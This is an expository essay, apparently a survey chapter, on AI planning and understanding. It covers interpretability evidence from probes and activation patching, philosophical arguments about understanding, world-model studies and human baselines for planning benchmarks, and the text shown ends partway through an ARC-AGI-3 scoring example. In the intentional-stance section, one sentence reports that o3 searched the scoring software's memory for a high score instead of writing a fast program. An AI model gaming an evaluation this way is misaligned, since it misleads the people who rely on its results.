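A model may also plan without writing anything down. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token it processes. Researchers look for plans in these numbers.

A *probe* is a small program trained to predict one fact from the activations. The simplest kind has a list of weights for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, then it picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers train the probe on some examples and test it on others. If a probe can predict the last word of a line before the model has written the line, the activations contain information about that word.

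But the network may not use this information. Suppose the first line of a poem ends in "light". The activations at the line break may contain a copy of that sound, which lets a probe predict that the next line will end in a word such as "night". The model could still produce the rhyme without using the copy, by attending to "light" itself at the end of the second line. The probe's prediction would still be right because both the copy and the rhyme come from "light".

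Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give an even simpler example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can probably predict many of the later numbers, but continuing the series requires no planning.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. For example, they could replace the activations at the line break after "light" with those from a line ending in "green". If the next line now rhymes with "green", the model was relying on what was stored at the line break. In *steering*, researchers add or strengthen a pattern of activations instead of copying one.

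This is stronger evidence than a probe, which can find activations that predict the output without affecting it, because the researchers change one thing and keep the rest of the input the same. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) build a theory of several tiers of understanding on such findings. They likewise treat activations that change the output as more than "a passive correlate".

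Interventions can also give misleading results. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and raised it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The experiment shows that the pattern can affect the output, but such an extreme value never occurs in normal use. Researchers therefore compare their changes with random changes of similar size, or copy activations from real runs.

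| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the plan with the actions | Whether the agent did what it wrote | Whether the plan caused the actions |
| Changing the written reasoning | Whether the answer depends on the text | What the network computes between the words |
| Probing | Whether information about a future step is present | Whether the network uses it |
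| Intervening on activations | Whether changing that information changes the output | How often the network relies on it in normal use |

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some of the first evidence of this kind came from games, where researchers know what a good plan looks like. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search, so the network had to choose a move after processing the position once.

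In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network found the knight move. It could have learned that such sacrifices often work, or it could have represented the later rook move that makes this one work.

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test the squares one at a time. They changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original run. Copying the activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In one middle layer, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square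 of the first move and the one the researchers had changed, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

A probe could also predict White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The low accuracy on the untrained copy shows that the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The researchers chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, which left 22,500 of the original 900,000. The results therefore show that the network can look ahead but not how often it does, and they cover only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines, though this varied greatly from one position to another.

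The network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines cases where the network fails because learned priors override its look-ahead. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't plan.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for whole plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. It played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets.

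The researchers first decided that the network would count as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

They then trained two probes for each square of the grid. One predicted whether the player would step onto the square again and from which direction. The other predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

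The arrows also changed as the network kept computing. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one example, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, and then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait five turns before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which the team took as a sign that the network was improving its plan. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because it comes mainly from examples like the blocked route.

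To test whether the plans affected behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the desired direction to those at the start of the long route. If the arrows only reflected a decision made elsewhere, these changes shouldn't have sent the network along the long route.

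The network took the player along the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer the researchers changed. The same method sent a box the long way in 56% to 81% of trials. Random patterns of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of trials for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. After the changes, the arrows in the researchers' examples also showed the longer route, which suggests that the network had formed a different plan and hadn't just been pushed off course.

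This is unusually complete evidence of planning inside a network, since it covers the plan, how it develops and how it affects the actions. But the network only plays games of this kind, and its activations have a separate place for each square of the board, a layout that a language model doesn't have.

### Rhymes that a language model plans in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it completes rhyming couplets. One first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had roughly expected the model to write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end.

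To trace the computation, they built a second model that imitates Claude but uses 30 million *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then tested this finding on Claude itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They also added features for "rabbit" and "green" to 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, and the rest of the line usually suited that word. For example, adding "green" after a first line about the moon's gentle light produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, this kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

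The features also affected the earlier words, so that the model chose words that led up to the last one, much as a planner works backward from a goal. If the features had affected only the last word, they might have been just an early preference for a rhyme.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan. They report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The result shows that a language model can plan a line in advance, but not how often models do so.

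### The same probe result in models that work differently

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and outsiders can't inspect its network. In 2026, several teams looked for similar planning in open-weight models.

By Hanna and Ameisen's strict standard, a model plans a word only if its activations cause it to write that word at least two tokens later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already have "Austin" in its activations. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" probably plays no part in choosing "is".

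Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a". On a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

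Turning off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an", and strengthening those features made models that had failed more likely to choose the correct article. The features had almost no effect when the correct word was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. When completing couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it.

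Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) proposed simpler tests, including steering, in *What's the plan?*. Ma and Rui (2026) report in *Where's the Plan?* that these tests showed most open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word of the first line.

Ma and Rui used both probing and patching on the same models. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes on the following words. From the probes alone, all three models would seem to plan at the line break.

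Patching gave different results. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break in Gemma-3-27B with those from a poem with another rhyme, the model switched to that rhyme in up to 63% of its completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change had almost no effect in any layer. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so those two models were using that word rather than the information present at the line break.

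The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of poems, with 20 completions for each. The plausible range is 48% to 78%, still far above the near-zero results for the other two models.

Gemma's result also shows that a failed intervention doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant. The network moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. The researchers measured no effect when they replaced the output of one head at a time, but replacing five together switched the rhyme in 46% of completions, apparently because several heads carry the same information.

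The patching experiment shows that Gemma uses a stored rhyme, but it doesn't test whether the model chooses a particular word and builds the line around it, as Claude did. The rhyming word comes only about eight tokens after the line break on average, while a software agent may write thousands of tokens between its plan and its last test. Neither the rhyme studies nor the game studies trace a plan over that distance.

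## Does successful planning show that a system understands the task?

Researchers can change a network's activations to show that it plans a rhyme, but this does not show that it understands the poem. An agent that repairs a concert website raises the same problem. Whether a good plan is evidence of understanding depends on what "understand" means, and people who argue about AI often use the word in different senses.

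### Three meanings of "understand"

In Sussman's three-block problem, block C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The problem is a convenient test case because these two subgoals conflict. Suppose a system returns the three-move plan that solves it.

In the least demanding sense, understanding a task means performing it reliably. A simple program meets this standard by putting every block on the table and then building the tower from the bottom up. On Sussman's problem, this program even finds the shortest plan, although it does not detect that the subgoals conflict.

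A more demanding sense of understanding requires grasping how the parts of the task depend on one another. The philosopher Stephen Grimm holds that someone with this grasp can anticipate how a change in one part would affect the rest. Alison Hills writes in *Understanding Why* (2016) that a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out what would happen in similar cases.

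In the blocks example, the explanation is that B still has to move and can't while A is on it. Someone who understands this can also answer "what if" questions. If B is already on C, only A has to move, but the simple program would take B off C and put it back. If C starts on B instead of on A, the planner can put B on C first without having to undo it.

Some philosophers think understanding also requires meaning, experience or purposes of one's own. A child playing with wooden blocks knows what the word "block" refers to, has felt one slip, and may want the tower to stand. On this view, a system could answer every "what if" question correctly and still not understand what it was doing.

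A valid plan for one problem is weak evidence that a system plans reliably, let alone that it understands the task. Valid plans for hundreds of varied problems establish reliability, but they show that the system grasps the task's dependencies only if a simpler method would have failed on some of those problems. Philosophers dispute whether such plans are evidence of understanding in the most demanding sense, and the best-known argument in that dispute is John Searle's Chinese room.

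### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as excellent answers. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it does nothing that the person doesn't do.

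According to the *systems reply*, the person is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't know what any character meant. Defenders of the reply respond that the person would have acquired a second set of abilities without having access to them, so the person's sincere denial of understanding Chinese wouldn't show that the system doesn't understand it.

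According to the *robot reply*, connecting the program to cameras and arms would link its symbols to things. Searle objected that the camera signals would reach the room as more symbols. This objection has less force against software agents. When an agent edits a file and a test fails, the file is itself made of symbols, so the gap between the agent's symbols and what they stand for is much smaller than with Chinese words or wooden blocks.

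Suppose the person in Searle's room receives the rules of Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised planning problem from PlanBench that uses "overcome" for stacking a block and "attack" for picking one up. The person may never guess that the puzzle is about blocks, but they could work out that overcoming A from B too early makes it impossible to attack B, and could answer questions about changed versions of the puzzle. They would grasp the dependencies without knowing what the words stand for. So even if Searle is right about meaning, a system could still understand a task in Hills's and Grimm's sense.

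### A table with every answer

The contents of the rulebook determine whether anything in the room understands the dependencies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block considered the most extreme case, an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. It finds one that matches the conversation so far and outputs the next line. The machine could talk like an intelligent person, but in Block's view it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

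Such a table is easy to make for Sussman's problem. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of starting and target arrangements. A table with a shortest plan for each pair would fit on a few pages and solve every three-block problem.

The usual reply is that larger tables can't exist. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways and 20 blocks in about 3 × 10²⁰, so a table for 20 blocks would need roughly 10⁴¹ entries. Block accepted that the conversation machine was impossible in practice, since his argument is about what intelligence is and needs only a conceivable case. But the size matters when judging real systems. No table could have supplied plans for the new competition tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in 2026, some of which had hundreds of blocks.

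A system can still take shortcuts without a table. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on the game Connect 4. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Even a large test of whether a system knows the game therefore has to include cases where the shortcut and real knowledge lead to different answers.

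### Goals and beliefs as predictions

Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) and later work that a system has goals and beliefs if assuming that it does predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. He thought that having goals and beliefs required nothing more. He called this way of predicting behavior the *intentional stance*. For example, people can predict what a chess program will do from its physics or its code, but both methods are slow. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move.

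The stance works well for many agents. An engineer who assumes that an agent "wants" the tests for the concert website to pass can predict that it will read the error message and inspect the stored dates, without knowing which commands it will use. The stance can also correct a mistaken description of an agent's goal. Assuming that o3 "wants" a high score predicts its search through the scoring software's memory much better than assuming that it "wants" to write a fast program.

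One objection to Dennett's method is that it also treats a thermostat as having beliefs and wanting the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted this but considered the case trivial, because a thermostat has almost no behavior to predict and describing its switch predicts that behavior just as well. Another objection is that goals would exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the patterns in behavior exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that some ways of predicting behavior really work better than others.

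Block's machine is a harder case because someone using the intentional stance would predict its conversation perfectly. Someone who agrees with Dennett can call the machine intelligent or point out that it can't be built, but neither response answers Block's claim that internal processes matter.

A practical advantage of the intentional stance is that its claims can turn out to be wrong. If an observer says an agent knows that the newsletter program reads the old dates, the observer should expect the agent to update that program before converting them. If the agent converts the dates first and breaks the newsletter, the observer has to withdraw or limit the claim.

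### Having a plan and writing one

People also attribute plans to agents, and a plan involves more than a goal and some beliefs. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a plan is a commitment. Someone who plans to fly to London on Friday has to work out the missing steps, such as buying a ticket, turns down invitations to dinner in Paris that evening, and doesn't reconsider the trip without a new reason, such as an airline strike.

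An agent's written plan works as a commitment only if it affects what the agent does later. Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from their plans, but by Bratman's standard, that alone doesn't prove a lack of commitment, because a good planner changes plans when there is good reason to. The concert agent changed its plan because a test had failed. An agent that skips the tests in its plan without any new information isn't committed to that plan.

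Researchers could check whether an agent's plan works as a commitment by offering the agent an option that conflicts with it. Suppose the agent is halfway through converting dates to a new format when the user asks for a report, and the quickest way to produce the report relies on the old format. If the plan works as a commitment, the agent should reject that method or revise the plan openly.

Sometimes the software around the model enforces the plan, as in the experiments where Oota and colleagues made agents keep to a planning mode. The commitment then belongs to the model and its software together, much as people rely on calendars and deadlines to keep to their plans. By contrast, the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied produced no text, but it had a plan in at least one of Bratman's senses, because the route stored in its activations controlled its moves.

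### Potemkin understanding

Teachers routinely infer understanding from a few correct answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference is justified for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and also write incorrect haikus. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that the person will also use the concept correctly.

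They call a set of questions a *keystone* if only a person who has understood the concept would answer all of them correctly. In their notation, an interpretation *f* labels each possible example as correct or incorrect, *f*\* is the right interpretation, and *F* is the set of all interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is as small as possible and

*f* = *f*\* on all of *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere, for every *f* in *F*.

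A language model may have an interpretation outside *F*, so it could pass the keystone questions and still fail elsewhere. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and after each correct definition, the model also had to use the concept in three ways. The study reports a "potemkin rate" for each type of use, which is easy to misread.

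| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing, which is right half the time, gives a rate of 1. Because the other two rates aren't doubled, the models appear worst at the task where they made the fewest errors.

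A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make, but people might well have made many errors too. Students often memorize a definition without being able to apply it, and some of the tasks were hard or open to dispute. For example, models had to write a text that showed two psychological biases and avoided a third, or decide whether the author of a Reddit post showed "naive cynicism". For the Reddit task, a majority of three experts decided the correct answer.

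Another experiment avoids part of this problem because it compares each model only with itself. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later said which it was. Without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, GPT-4o in 32%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2%. In a third experiment, models wrote questions, answered them, sometimes with a slight error they had been told to include, and then graded the answers. o3-mini graded about a third of the answers incorrectly, so reasoning had not removed the inconsistency in general.

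All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the numbers don't describe current systems. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on them, and it applies to planning. If a person solves Sussman's problem on the first try, an observer can reasonably assume the person noticed the conflict. The same plan from a language model supports that assumption only if models fail in the ways people do.

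### The taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues had already published a well-known case in which good performance seemed to hide a lack of knowledge. They used taxi rides in Manhattan to train three networks of the type used in language models. The networks never saw a map, only each ride's starting point, destination and series of directions, such as "north" or "southeast". One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and the third from random routes.

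All three networks then produced valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time. The first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. The researchers also tested whether the networks had learned the street map. Where a taxi can go from an intersection doesn't depend on how it got there, so a network that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, the network trained on random routes scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

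The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions. It included streets running in impossible directions and others that would have had to pass above the rest of the city. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan. They also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows the share of valid routes.

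| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The strange map came from a network that handled detours well, while a different network failed when given a few detours. So the map can't be a simple measure of what a network has learned. Summaries often combine the two results, including *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey that lists the study among the evidence against world models.

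Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the original networks to find out what had gone wrong. The network trained on random routes had an accurate map and used it to choose turns. It had a distinct pattern of activations for nearly every intersection, and the researchers could "teleport" the taxi by replacing the pattern for its current position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It did so in 8% of trials when they used a random intersection's pattern instead, and never when they left the pattern unchanged.

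The network sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. Its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and the signal for the current position became weak when the taxi had driven a long way and was still far from its destination. The pattern for another intersection could then become the strongest, and the network would produce a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Long drives with far to go were about 50 times as common in the test as in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the rides still failed, which a weak signal alone does not explain.

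The original conclusion is much better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of intersections in them, and these networks failed the detour test on almost every ride. Performance on detours distinguished networks with good maps from those with poor maps, but performance on ordinary rides didn't, because both kinds of network gave nearly perfect directions under normal conditions.

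*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that such a network, trained on the shortest routes, became better at treating equivalent routes alike when it was given a different training objective. None of these networks is a general language model, but the original study also tested some general language models on a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Newer models seem to have improved at navigation. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), models moved through partly hidden maps described in text. Only those trained to reason at length reached their destinations reliably, and GPT-5 hardly ever ran into a wall.

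### Concepts, states and principles

The taxi study shows that a yes-or-no answer can mislead, because a network can represent the map but lose track of its position on it. Beckmann and Queloz had earlier proposed three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence from inside a network.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different forms in which one thing appears. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge was active whether the input was the bridge's name, a description in another language or a photograph. The equivalent in the blocks task would be a single pattern for "nothing is on top of this block", however the prompt was worded.

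*State-of-the-world understanding* means representing facts and keeping them up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which one move can flip many disks. Researchers could read the contents of all 64 squares from its activations. When they changed the stored color of a disk, the network output moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. A planner needs the same ability to track where each block is after every move.

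*Principled understanding* means replacing many separate facts with a rule that connects them. One small network learned addition on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorized the examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to answer nearly all new sums correctly. Researchers found that it was turning each number into an angle and combining the angles with formulas such as

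cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

Going once around the circle brings the total back to the start, as on a clock. The same rule gives the answer for every pair of numbers, so the network no longer needed the memorized sums.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some deep and some shallow, that work at the same time with little central control, and they don't conclude that it understands as people do. Othello-GPT, for example, also has rules of thumb about which squares players tend to use late in a game, and in the last few moves it seems to rely less on its record of the board. In another case, researchers found a mechanism that checked whether an argument was logically valid, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when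 its premises were absurd.

If planning works the same way, a single plan, good or bad, reveals little about which mechanisms a model has. People use shortcuts too, but according to Beckmann and Queloz, they differ from models in that they can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish between principles a network acquired in training and the ability to discover a new one while working on a problem. They consider the evidence that language models have this ability to be weaker.

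The three tiers rest on the assumption that understanding consists of seeing connections. Someone who agrees with Searle will reject that assumption regardless of the evidence about activations. Most of the clearest examples also come from small networks trained on a single task. They show what this kind of network can learn, but they don't establish what a commercial agent does when it repairs a website.

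### Tests that separate the positions

The useful tests are those in which a system using a shortcut would behave differently from one that understands the task. Each of the following tests starts from Sussman's problem.

| Test | Change to the problem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rule | A block can now move together with everything on top of it | The conflict disappears, and either subgoal can come first without being undone |
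| Forbidden action | C may not touch the table, but a spare block D is standing there | Put C on D, then B on C and A on B |
| Unsolvable task | The table has room for only two stacks | No plan exists |
| Explaining a failure | A plan put A on B first and needed five moves | B still had to move, and couldn't with A on top of it |
| Transfer | The task is to lock a shed and put a mower inside | Put the mower in first |

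A table of three-block solutions fails when the rules change. The program that puts every block on the table breaks the ban on C and can't detect that the unsolvable task has no solution. A system that represents why the subgoals conflict should pass all five tests, including unpublished versions. It should also pass in several variations, because a single success could be luck.

The unsolvable version is easy to verify because, with room for two stacks, the blocks can reach only four arrangements, including the starting one, and none is the goal. The language models in earlier experiments did poorly on impossible tasks, even when they were good at finding plans.

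Explanations need a second check, because a model can produce a textbook explanation that doesn't match its own method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. The tester can ask the system to use the explanation, for example to predict which other starting positions would cause the same trouble. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tested AI systems on both stating and using rules, in simulated universes with altered laws of physics. In five trials with altered drag, the systems always predicted the results well enough to pass, but they identified the altered law only once. In five trials with altered gravity, they found roughly the right law four times, but only one trial passed the test of long-range prediction. The study had graded just 22 of its 60 planned trials, so the rates may change, but the results still show that stating a rule and using it can each occur without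 the other.

Another way to check whether a system understands the rules is to have it write them as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and three other models this way. It checks separately whether each program runs and is consistent, and whether its content is right.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately even for new solar systems. They then trained it briefly on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. The orbits all came from Newton's law of gravity, so a network that had discovered the law should have needed few examples. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and they implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. The study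 compares the network to Johannes Kepler, who described the orbits precisely decades before Newton explained them. Kepler still understood something about planets, so failure to transfer counts against a grasp of the underlying principle but leaves room for a more limited kind of understanding.

Researchers should give people the same tests they give AI systems. Without human results, they can't tell whether a system failed because it didn't understand the task or because the question was badly worded.

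### Disputes that no test would settle

A future agent might pass every test of this kind, and researchers might find that it keeps an accurate record of the situation and uses it to choose its actions. This would settle the question for anyone who equates understanding with reliable performance, and almost settle it for anyone who follows Grimm or Hills. It would not refute Searle, who already assumes perfect behavior in his argument. He points out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, however accurate it is. Critics reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm, which a computer can only simulate, or more like a calculation, which it can actually perform.

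Block and Dennett would also still disagree. Examining a machine's internals can show whether it contains a table or a model of the blocks, but no experiment can show whether that difference should matter to the meaning of "intelligent". Similarly, researchers could agree on the exact mix of mechanisms in a network but disagree about how many shortcuts a system can use and still count as understanding, and measurements can't settle that disagreement.

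Understanding a task might also require having a stake in it. The concert agent pursues a goal that a user typed in, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it cares whether the dates work. An employee who repairs the same website may not care about concerts either, but wants to keep the job. Whether a system needs a stake of its own depends on what "understanding" means, so a better plan wouldn't settle the question.

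## How should AI planning be compared with human planning?

Researchers who disagree about what understanding is can still give a person and an AI system the same planning problem and compare the results. The comparison depends on choices that a headline score doesn't show, such as who took part, what they were paid for, how much time and how many attempts they had, and whether the researchers counted solutions, actions, minutes or dollars.

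### What a human baseline measures

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the tasks given to an AI system. To collect one for the blocks-world problems in PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each, picked at random from the 600 used to test language models. Thirty-nine people (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of their plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for the shortest plan. On the same kind of problem, GPT-4 solved 34.3% in 2023, and o1-preview solved 97.8% a year later.

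People clearly did better than GPT-4 and worse than o1-preview, even allowing for the small sample (the plausible range for the human figure is about 65% to 87%). But a model's figure is its success rate over hundreds of problems, while the human figure is the share of people who solved a single problem. The human result could mean that each person would solve about 78% of such problems, or that most people would solve nearly all of them and the rest would solve none because they had misread the rules. In the second case, a model with a 90% success rate would beat the human average and still do worse than most people.

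The people in this study also saw only the ordinary version of the problems. The study therefore has no human score to compare with o1-preview's 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, and it doesn't show how much the misleading names would confuse people.

Other benchmarks made quite different choices. *VISTA* (2026) describes three of them:

| Benchmark | People | Conditions | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
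| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public per game | Up to 30 minutes per game, first attempt | Number of actions used by a middling player |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Two minutes per game, ten games each | Median score |
| Baby Vision | 16 people with at least a bachelor's degree | All 388 questions | Accuracy (95.0% on mazes) |

"Human level" means different things in AI GameStore and METR's work, though both choices of baseline are valid. AI GameStore uses the median player after two minutes of an unfamiliar video game, so an AI system that beats this baseline has outperformed a beginner. METR times people with relevant professional skills. A human baseline is also not an upper limit on performance, since classical planners solve every problem in PlanBench's blocks-world set in a fraction of a second.

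### Games without instructions

The most detailed recent comparison is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things, then plan a way through increasingly difficult levels.

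To avoid giving either side an advantage in knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and tried not to copy existing games. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Twenty-five of the games are public, and the rest are hidden so that developers can't train models on them.

ARC Prize tested 486 people in person in San Francisco, according to the technical report. They came from varied professional backgrounds and had no special training. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the participant finished. People got one attempt at each game and could restart the level they were on. After 20 minutes on a game, a tester asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people received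 the same information as the AI systems, and neither group was told that this was an ARC Prize test.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. But only 145 of the 342 attempts it lists across the 25 public games (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

The choice of games also favored people. Testers tried out 414 candidate games, and developers revised or dropped any that fewer than two people could finish. They didn't do the same for games that were too hard for AI systems. A low AI score on such a test shows that people can do some tasks AI can't, but not that people are better at unfamiliar games in general. This selection also makes a high AI score more impressive.

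### From actions to a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures *action efficiency*, which is how few actions a system needs to reach a goal, compared with people who are meeting the same task for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rules. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

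(*h*/*a*)², but never more than 1.15.

An uncompleted level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, because the first level is little more than a tutorial. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the report's own text also gives 1.15 as the maximum.)

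Suppose an agent plays a fictional game with five levels and gets stuck on the last one:

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
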